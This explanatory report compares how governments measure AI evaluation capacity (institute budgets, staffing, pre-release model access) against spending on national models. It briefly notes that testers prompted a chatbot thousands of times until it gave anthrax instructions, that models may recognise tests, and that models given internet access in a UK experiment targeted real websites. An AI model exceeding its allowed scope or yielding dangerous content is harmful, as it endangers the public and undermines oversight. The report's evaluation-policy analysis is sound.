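# Indicators for comparing national AI evaluation capacity with model-building spending

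## What governments test, what they build, and why the two are compared

Evaluation capacity is a government's ability to find out what an AI model can do and how it fails, whether officials run the tests themselves or direct others to run them. Governments began to build this capacity in earnest in 2023, when a few private companies were producing the most capable models and ministries had little means of checking the companies' claims about them. Many governments also pay for AI models of their own. No agreed method exists for measuring testing efforts across countries or comparing them with model-building efforts, and the proposed indicators differ in what they count.

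### What a government evaluation involves

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes evaluations as techniques that test AI systems across tasks to learn how they behave and what they can do. Government testers concentrate on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example, or act harmfully on its own.

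Governments usually get the models they test from the companies that built them, under voluntary agreements. The UK's AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Its US counterpart, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements give the government pre-deployment access, meaning it can examine a model before its public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. A government needs no permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer publishes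 the trained parameters for anyone to download.

Voluntary access can also lapse. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the UK institute. By December, however, the institute was publishing tests of two OpenAI models.

One example of government testing is the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in 2026. The testers first gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden marker. They then placed it in a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32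 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

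Tests of this kind quickly stop being useful. The institute warned in April that simulated networks without defences would stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it later introduced a harder test that had taken five months to design, build and secure. An OpenAI model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats to this result: the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no human team defended the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's computer security advisory agency, still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

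Developers use evaluation findings to try to fix faults, and security agencies use them to prepare for threats. The public sees only some of the findings. The UK institute keeps much of its research private. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported that the centre still published none of its research.

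### AI safety institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models or develops tests for them, whatever its official name. The UK provided the template for these institutes. Its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute that same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

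Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. Their survey is now mainly a historical record of how small the field was in October 2024. They counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one (the other four were the EU, Singapore, France and Canada), and among the first wave only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Some governments had built a new organisation, while others gave the task to an existing one, as Singapore did by redesignating a research centre. Australia and India have since joined the list.

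The UK body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reported. In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, and its web page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The wording matches President Trump's directive that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The duties listed on the page repeat those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

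The institutes also belong to an international network, which the US commerce secretary launched at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the group would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The network works mainly on evaluation methods. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul the members presented their first joint guidance, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. It covers how to choose benchmarks, how to make results comparable between evaluators, and how to elicit the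 full ability of a model that may perform poorly if a test is set up carelessly.

Most of these bodies are advisory. The first-wave institutes had no regulatory powers, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the US centre. The centre seems to have run tests days before Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but to have had little influence on the decision. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can request information from developers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act (Variengien and Martinet, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*).

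### National model programmes

A national model programme is state funding, in cash or computing time, for building AI models within the country. South Korea's science ministry supplies computing power and data to competing teams led by domestic companies, and eliminates teams in successive rounds of judging. Japan's economy ministry runs GENIAC, which helps firms and research groups pay for the computing they need to train models. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises computing for start-ups such as Sarvam AI that build models for Indian languages. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the open model Apertus on a public supercomputer.

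Governments build models for several overlapping reasons. Commercial models tend to work best in English and a few other widely written languages, and governments elsewhere want systems that serve their own schools, courts and offices. Ministers also hope to develop a domestic industry and a supply of people who know how to train models. They fear dependence on foreign suppliers as well. Reuters notes that the five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power are all based in the United States, and the export controls on Mythos and Fable showed that a foreign government can interrupt the supply of a model overnight.

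Governments that build AI models do not always test them. Japan and South Korea belong to the network of institutes. Switzerland and India do not, though India has its own institute.

The worry behind the comparison is that a state may fund models faster than it learns to test them, and then release them or build them into public services when no official can find their faults. People more often raise this worry about AI spending in general. The New York Times article says that global investment in AI safety has been small compared with the sums spent on building and selling the technology, and it quotes Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, on how fast the technology moves compared with the institutions that must respond. Most of the money for building AI is private, however, so whether governments neglect testing in their own budgets needs separate evidence.

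Many national models lag far behind the most capable ones. A model that can barely complete a beginner's hacking exercise hardly needs the tests designed for Mythos, and a government with few testers may do better to have them test the foreign systems its citizens already use. If so, a country could spend heavily on a national model and little on dangerous-capability evaluations without being reckless.

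It is less clear how long such a lag offers protection. A model one year behind would have completed none of the expert-level challenges in the Mythos test, but at the same pace of improvement it would pass most of them a year later. The AI Security Institute also found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The developers of these two models are among the strongest in open-weight AI, so a typical national programme probably trails by more. But a programme that adapts a downloaded model, instead of training its own from scratch, starts with most of that model's abilities, so the argument that its lag offers protection is much weaker.

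### What an indicator has to do

Input indicators measure the money, staff, and evaluation compute that a government puts into testing. Evaluation compute is the computing power or purchased model use devoted to running tests. Output indicators measure what the work produces, such as tests and reports. Outcome indicators measure what changes in the world as a result, above all the failures that testers find or prevent. For example, the five months of work on the UK institute's harder network are an input, and the published results are an output. If a company read those results and fixed a security flaw in its own network, that would be an outcome.

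Governments care most about outcomes but have the least information about them. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the European think tank CFG, tabulated funding for most of the institutes it covered and described funding as an input to talent. It said outcomes were hard to assess because the network was so young.

An indicator has to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, according to Transformer, the US centre continued to test models after the administration halted its reports, so a count of published reports would have wrongly shown a collapse in testing.

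The second is reliability, which means that two people who count separately get the same figure. Published figures don't always meet this standard. In 2026 Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times that of the US centre, and a few months later the Associated Press put it at about eight times. Counts of institutes can also differ. Araujo and colleagues included the EU's AI Office among the bodies that resemble an institute, while CFG argued at about the same time that it is not one.

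The rival proposals differ mostly in which indicators they use. The simplest counts resources, on the grounds that a government without testers, money or computing power cannot test much. Another counts access and results, meaning the models an institute examined before release and what it published about them. The evaluation-to-building ratio divides a state's yearly spending on evaluating AI models by its yearly spending on national model programmes. An audit, modelled on those in civil aviation, would have outside inspectors ask a state's authorities a standard list of questions and request evidence for each answer. Scoring countries from public documents is cheaper and lets a small team cover many states, but it risks rewarding governments for what they write down. Some proposals would not compare states individually, because institutes can share the work. Japan's institute, for example,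 planned to draw on its partners' evaluations and announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

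## Counting budgets and technical staff

The simplest way to compare evaluation capacity is to count what each government puts into it, mainly money and specialists. Specialists design the tests, build the simulated networks or sets of biology questions they need, run them and interpret the results, and this work requires salaries and computers. A government that pays for none of this has to rely on another country's testers. Japan's institute planned to do so in part.

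Resource figures are also easier to find than most others. Legislatures vote on budgets, so ministries have to publish and defend their numbers, and a budget is harder to inflate than a list of aims. Spending can be compared across countries by converting currencies, at least in principle. Secrecy also affects budget figures less than output figures. When the administration stopped the US centre's reports in June 2026, the centre's funding for the year did not change.

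Officials describe money as a limit on testing. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He said he wanted the centre to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty", which would take resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

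Low budget and staffing figures are more informative than high ones. An institute with three testers almost certainly cannot examine every major model for cyber, biological and other risks, but one with 300 could still spend its time on poor tests. Judging whether extra money buys better tests requires other evidence.

### Funding in the UK

The UK has published more figures than any other government, but they are hard to reconcile. According to CFG, the institute started with over £100 million and a promise that its yearly budget would stay at the 2024–25 level until 2030. CFG's summary table shortens this to £100 million with funding secured until 2030, which readers could easily mistake for a single sum spread over the whole period, or less than £20 million a year.

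The clearest number comes from the AI Security Institute, whose website in mid-2026 listed £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grants. The page also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams, but not their size. The £66 million probably leaves out much of the institute's evaluation compute, because its testers have priority access to public machines that other programmes pay for.

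According to a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, the institute also got £240 million from the government in 2025, but the column does not state how many years the money covers. An opinion column is a weak source for a budget settlement, so the £66 million figure is safer to use.

In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, but the years it covers are unclear. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, though it does for some other items in the package, including £10 million "per year" for work on how AI will change jobs and £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. The AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, gives no period either, nor does the list of Budget measures in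 *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the UK technology industry's trade association.

The government has not published a schedule for the extra £120 million, so the money cannot yet be included in a yearly comparison. If the institute receives it on top of its current budget over three years, its yearly funding rises from £66 million to £106 million. Over five years, it rises to £90 million.

### Funding in the United States

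FedScoop reports that the US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. That figure is a maximum, because the statement accompanying the spending law provides "up to" $10 million, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* shows. Transformer puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

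The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing document for the July hearing. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million would fund research and the publication of evaluations of the most advanced models. The administration made this request in April, two months before it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so funding for publication does not guarantee that the centre will publish.

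Congress has considered a bill, H.R. 9363, that would give the centre a permanent basis in law. As written, it would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, which is less than the White House has requested. An authorisation only permits spending; Congress must appropriate the money separately and can appropriate less. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

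The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but the House Science Committee recorded his amendment as withdrawn. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte repeated in July that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". But he had acknowledged in June that nobody could yet know exactly how much the work would cost, so his estimate is a rough judgement about a growing list of duties and a poor benchmark for other countries.

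Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). The government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's funding, so the centre probably still has about $10 million a year, plus its loan.

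House and Senate appropriators have drafted proposals for NIST's funding, but neither is law. Budget slides that NIST (2026) prepared in June show that the House draft would give the agency's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, close to the $729.2 million requested, though this total does not separate out the centre's share. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* sets out a November proposal that supports research at NIST in AI and other fields.

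Congress may be more willing to approve a larger budget next year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment. However, any bill that has not passed when the new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

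### The figures side by side

Outside the UK and the United States, the figures are older and mostly second-hand. The table below gives each one with its date. Where a figure is marked "Not found", the government may still publish it.

| Government | Yearly budget | Years covered | Technical staff | Total staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million | Each financial year (as of mid-2026) | More than 100 (mid-2026) | Roughly 100 (May 2026) | AI Security Institute; total staff from The Indian Express |
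| United States | Up to $10 million; about $15 million with the loan | Fiscal 2026 | Not found | Not found | Federal Budget IQ; Transformer |
| EU (AI Office) | Not found; €46.5 million to set up | Start-up sum, reported in 2024 | Not found | Not found | CFG |
| Canada | C$10 million on average (C$50 million in all) | 2024–2029 | Not found | Not found | CFG |
| Singapore | Not found; S$50 million to set up | Start-up grant of 2022 | Not found | Not found | CFG |
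| Japan | Not found; "unclear" in 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | CFG |
| France | Not found; "unclear" in 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | CFG |
| South Korea | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | None |
| India | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | None |
| Australia | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | None |
| China | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | None |

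Only three of the eleven rows contain a yearly budget, and the Canadian one is an average, so spending may have been lower at first. The start-up sums for the EU and Singapore do not belong in a ranking of yearly budgets. The European Commission took the €46.5 million from existing budgets for an office that also enforces the AI Act, so some of it paid for lawyers and regulators. Singapore's grant went to a research centre two years before the government made it the country's AI safety institute, and CFG could not establish how much of the money was left.

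The UK row also contains an apparent contradiction, since an institute cannot have more technical staff than staff.

### Making the figures comparable

Turning such numbers into a fair comparison takes several corrections, and the UK figures show what each one does.

Comparing pledges requires converting each one to a yearly amount. Canada's C$50 million over five years becomes C$10 million a year. The UK is harder because reported totals differ. A New York Times report from May 2026, carried by the Indian Express, put the institute's government backing at £360 million, while Mint gave £240 million. The October announcement does not explain the £120 million difference, because the £360 million figure was published five months earlier.

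The totals may cover different periods. At £60 million a year, which is near the institute's stated budget, £240 million would last four years and £360 million would last six. The larger figure could also be a running total since 2023, although the first £100 million and the later £240 million add up to only £340 million. Both explanations are guesses. Dividing £360 million by three years would give the UK £120 million a year, almost twice what the institute reports. The comparison should therefore use a yearly figure, where one exists, instead of a total without dates.

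The British financial year begins in April and the American one in October, so US fiscal 2026 covers the second half of one British year and the first half of the next. This hardly affects comparisons while budgets are flat, but it could affect them a good deal after a large increase.

**Comparisons should separate promises from spending.** Of the American figures, $100 million is what a sponsor hoped for, $27 million was requested, $20 million was a proposed authorisation and $10 million was appropriated. Comparing a British announcement with an American appropriation would favour the UK. None of these sums shows what an institute actually spent, which may be less if it could not fill its posts. Audited accounts would show this, but they appear late, and a parent ministry's accounts may not list the institute separately. Until accounts with that detail are available, a comparison should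 use the money a government has formally allocated for the year. The loan to the US centre needs a separate entry because the centre may have to repay it from later budgets.

**The budget count should exclude grants to outside researchers unless they pay for government tests.** One UK institute programme for outside researchers, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000. A university that uses such a grant to study how critical systems fail may produce useful science without adding to the government's own ability to test a model. But if officials commission a particular test and receive the results, the money should count, because evaluation capacity includes tests a government directs.

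The institute's page gives no period for its £15 million in grants, and its use of the word "mobilize" suggests that partners may provide some of the money. Taking the full amount from a single year's budget would leave £51 million, while spreading it evenly over three years would leave £61 million in each.

Market exchange rates can mislead when comparing budgets, so it is better to use purchasing-power rates, which correct for differences in what money buys in each country. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year in Washington and an equally good one costs the equivalent of $120,000 in Seoul, then at market rates a Korean institute with 100 such engineers would appear to have a budget 40% smaller than an American institute with the same staff.

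Standard purchasing-power rates are poorly suited to institutes' budgets because they reflect prices across a whole economy, while institutes buy computing time and access to models on a world market, and the best researchers can move abroad. A sensible method is to convert pay at the purchasing-power rate and computing purchases at the market exchange rate. Few institutes are likely to publish that split, so a comparison may have to show the whole budget converted both ways.

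At the market rate the New York Times used, about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million. That is 8.8 times the US centre's appropriation but only 5.9 times its funding with the loan included. The loan therefore probably explains why Transformer put the UK's advantage at almost six times and the Associated Press later put it at about eight. Excluding £15 million in grants from the UK figure while keeping the loan in the US figure lowers the ratio to about 4.5. The UK is well ahead in every version, but its lead nearly doubles depending on whether the grants and the loan are counted, which a headline figure would not show.

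**Staff are best counted in full-time equivalents.** One full-time equivalent is the regular hours that a full-time employee works in a year, so five specialists who each spend one day a week at an institute add up to one. Counting posts can overstate staffing because some may be vacant. For example, the American budget request would support 34 new positions for AI work at NIST, but that does not mean the centre would gain 34 testers.

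The British headcounts, for example, of "roughly 100 employees" and "100+ technical staff" can both be true if the second includes contractors or people on loan whom the first leaves out. The newspaper may also have mistaken the number of technical staff for the number of employees, or the institute may have grown between the two counts. The two figures alone don't show which explanation is right, but the institute could settle the question with a single table of full-time equivalents for employees, contractors and staff on loan on one date.

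This makes the US headcount uncertain too. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times the US centre's staff. If the UK figure used was 100, the US centre had at most 33 people. If it also included 50 policy and operations staff, the US centre could have had almost 50.

A fair count of technical staff would include people who spend at least half their working time designing, building, running or analysing tests of AI models. It would exclude policy advisers and researchers who work mainly on making models safer. The UK institute studies how to align and control AI systems as well as testing what they can do, so this count would probably exclude some of its 100 or more technical staff. In the US, H.R. 9363 would add another category by capping the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment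 too. A legal category like this might exclude software engineers who do much of the testing.

### Objections to counting resources

A headcount can miss seconded staff and people whose work is secret. Some of the UK institute's staff come from intelligence agencies. If an agency lends an expert and keeps paying the salary, the institute gains a tester but its budget doesn't change.

Other bodies may also do related work. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. That unit will presumably need people who understand how models fail. The institute's extra £120 million was part of an AI security package that techUK put at more than £415 million, though much of the rest pays for other work, such as biological surveillance and cyber defence.

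Governments could meet most of this objection by publishing one full-time-equivalent total that includes people on loan, without names or duties. This would work less well for classified units, because a government may want to hide even their size. Published figures are then a minimum, and the shortfall is likely to be largest where intelligence agencies do much of the state's testing. Ranking countries with similar published totals would therefore be unreliable. Hidden staff are less likely to account for a gap as wide as the one between the UK institute and the US centre, but a large secret American programme could still narrow it.

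Two institutes with equal headcounts may also employ people of very different ability, partly because of what they pay. According to The Indian Express, the UK institute pays everyone except its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. People who accept such a cut are unlikely to be a random sample of the field. Some will be unusually committed, but other people with the same skills will never apply, or will leave after a year or two.

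The evidence does not show that pay limits leave governments with weak testers. Transformer described the US centre as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But a small team of experts can lose most of its knowledge if a few people leave. An input indicator can capture part of this risk if governments also report average length of service, unfilled posts and the highest salary they can offer a specialist. It would still miss political interference. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the US centre, which did not change the budget or, presumably, the number of posts.

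The last objection is that institutes inside larger agencies often have no budget line of their own. This is less of a problem for the US centre, because Congress names it, but the same statement that allows it up to $10 million also directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work. The House Science Committee document lists $56 million for NIST's AI activities in fiscal 2026 and includes the proposed increase for the centre in that line, which suggests that the centre's $10 million is also part of it. Some of the remaining $46 million may support the science of testing. The UK institute has 8.8 times as much money as the US centre alone, or 1.6 times as much as the whole NIST line.

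A practical method is to report two figures, a narrow one for the unit that runs the tests and a wide one for all public work on measuring AI, and to compare only figures of the same kind. Comparing the UK institute's £66 million with NIST's $56 million would set a narrow figure against a wide one, because the UK figure leaves out whatever other British agencies spend on AI measurement.

Where no budget line exists, spending can be estimated from staff numbers. France's evaluation centre, for example, is a joint effort of Inria, a national computing research institute, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. If both disclosed how many full-time equivalents they assign to the centre, analysts could get a usable estimate by multiplying each number by that body's average cost per employee, then adding purchases of computing and equipment.

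## Counting access to unreleased models and published results

An institute with a large budget and good staff may still be unable to examine an important unreleased model, because the company that built it decides who gets access. Counting the models that testers can access and the results they publish about them therefore comes closer to measuring actual testing than a budget does.

Early access matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations, because developers and security agencies can then act on the findings before attackers have the model. Published results let outside experts see which tests an institute ran, how many attempts it allowed and what it left out.

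### Why a list of agreements is not enough

Signed agreements are the easiest thing to count, and on that measure the British and American institutes are nearly level. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the US centre had agreements with five developers in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated deals from 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones on 5 May. The article treats these five as all the major American developers, although Meta is not among them.

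A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the UK has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK institute alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Eastern Eye includes Meta among the developers the institute works with. The British total is therefore four, or five if Meta is counted.

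These totals don't show what the agreements provide. The ministerial answer was a reply to a parliamentary question about whether the three British memoranda contained specific, measurable deliverables. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in March 2026 that they support cooperation with industry, and referred to the published texts. A promise to cooperate doesn't specify which models an institute will receive, in what form or when. Anthropic had signed one of these memoranda, yet in September it did not give the institute its new model, Mythos 5.1.

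### A scale of access depth

A better indicator would record how much access testers have to each model, from the interface any customer can use to the trained model itself.

| Level | What testers get | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public interface | The chat window or paid connection that any customer uses | How the released product behaves with its safeguards on |
| 2. Early interface | The same connection before public release | The same, while the developer can still make changes |
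| 3. Reduced safeguards | A version that refuses few or no requests | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
| 4. Reasoning records | The text a model generates while working towards an answer | How it reached a result, and whether it appeared to recognise the test |
| 5. Model weights | The trained parameters, to run on government computers | How the model changes with retraining, and what happens inside it |

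The third level matters because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. The Indian Express described a visit during which UK testers sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. This showed that its safeguards were weak, but if the chatbot had kept refusing, the testers could not have told whether it was unable to produce the instructions or its safeguards were blocking them. Testers can find out by using a version with reduced safeguards, though they still need the ordinary version to check whether the safeguards work.

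Records of how a model reached its result are useful because a correct result can hide mistakes. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that only checks whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake made in the process. A log of the agent's actions would reveal the mistake. Reasoning records may help explain it, but they are imperfect evidence because a model's written reasoning does not always match what determined its answer.

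Companies have good reason to resist handing over model weights, because a copy on government computers would give thieves another target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

An institute may get deeper access to a model after its release than before. For example, any government can obtain the weights of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, but usually only after its release. An indicator should therefore record an institute's deepest access before release separately from its deepest access afterwards.

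The count should also record how long testers had access to each model. In the hardened network test that the UK institute published in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. Running GPT-6 Astra one attempt at a time, testers could complete 16 median runs in 30 days but only one in two days. Testers with enough evaluation compute could run several copies at once. Extra days would not help much if testers still had to build the test.

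The usefulness of access also depends on whether an institute can publish its findings. Some institutes may be free to publish whatever they find, while others may need the developer's consent or have to keep the findings secret. The basis for access matters too, since it may be a law or a company's consent, which the company can withdraw.

### Consent in the UK and the US, law in the EU

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the UK institute depends on companies' consent because it has no legal power to make them share a model, and that only new legislation could change this. The institute's testers still reach at least the third level with some models, since they examined the OpenAI models in the December test with safeguards disabled.

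It is less clear how much the AI Security Institute learns about how companies build their models. The institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times article in The Indian Express reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their safety procedures but keep their training methods private. A scorer who relied only on the institute's website would probably rate its access too highly.

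American access also depends on developers' consent, but it now has two routes. The US centre's agreements cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified facilities, according to NIST. In June 2026 an executive order added a separate process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. National security agencies set a secret threshold, and developers may volunteer to find out whether a model meets it. If it does, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases the model to a first group of "trusted partners".

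The order expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* shows. It also makes access subject to nondisclosure requirements, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could comply by offering a week.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well this process works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. In September, organisations from the left and the right asked the administration to release its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

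The EU's access has a legal basis in its AI Act, which sets rules for general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to check compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could spread across the EU, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

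The EU's powers under Article 92 might extend to model weights, although the article does not mention them. The powers exist to check compliance with a law whose duties apply to models that developers place on the European market, so they seem to offer little help with routine testing before release. They probably would not cover a model such as Mythos 5.1 either, if its developer offered it only to American organisations. The EU has the firmest legal claim to access of the three, but it could still get access to the most important models later than the UK.

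The UK institute has tested more than 30 models, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These totals use different units, because separate tests of one model for cyber and biological risks might count as two evaluations. No comparable total was found for the EU, whose powers were only four months old at the start of December.

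### How UK access changed in 2026

Consent can change quickly, as the UK's experience in 2026 shows. In April the institute received Claude Mythos Preview, when no other government outside the United States had it. It published its findings on 13 April (MLex, 2026), six days after Anthropic announced the model.

This access continued for some months. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute could also test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had otherwise limited to selected American organisations.

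The institute then cut back some testing itself. In July it gave models unrestricted internet access during an experiment, and some of them targeted real websites instead of simulated ones. Eastern Eye reports that the institute later admitted it should have supervised the models more closely, and that it tightened its controls and suspended further tests of Mythos. A fall in testing can therefore be a sensible response to an accident, so an indicator should record the reason for the fall.

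In early September it emerged that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the institute for pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. At that stage the exclusion could have been a one-off decision, a possibility that The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* raised.

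On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico relied on a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the senior administration official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, US agencies had presumably finished reviewing Mythos Preview before the UK institute received it in April.

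On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and restored access after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. The next day, Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. He did not name all the models, so his statement does not establish that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access to any other model.

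Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the reports by Politico and The Telegraph. But on 9 September, 32 days before access returned, Semafor had already reported that Mythos 5.1 was being withheld. An indicator that relies on press reports will often contain errors like this, because neither companies nor governments publish the dates on which testers gain or lose access to a model.

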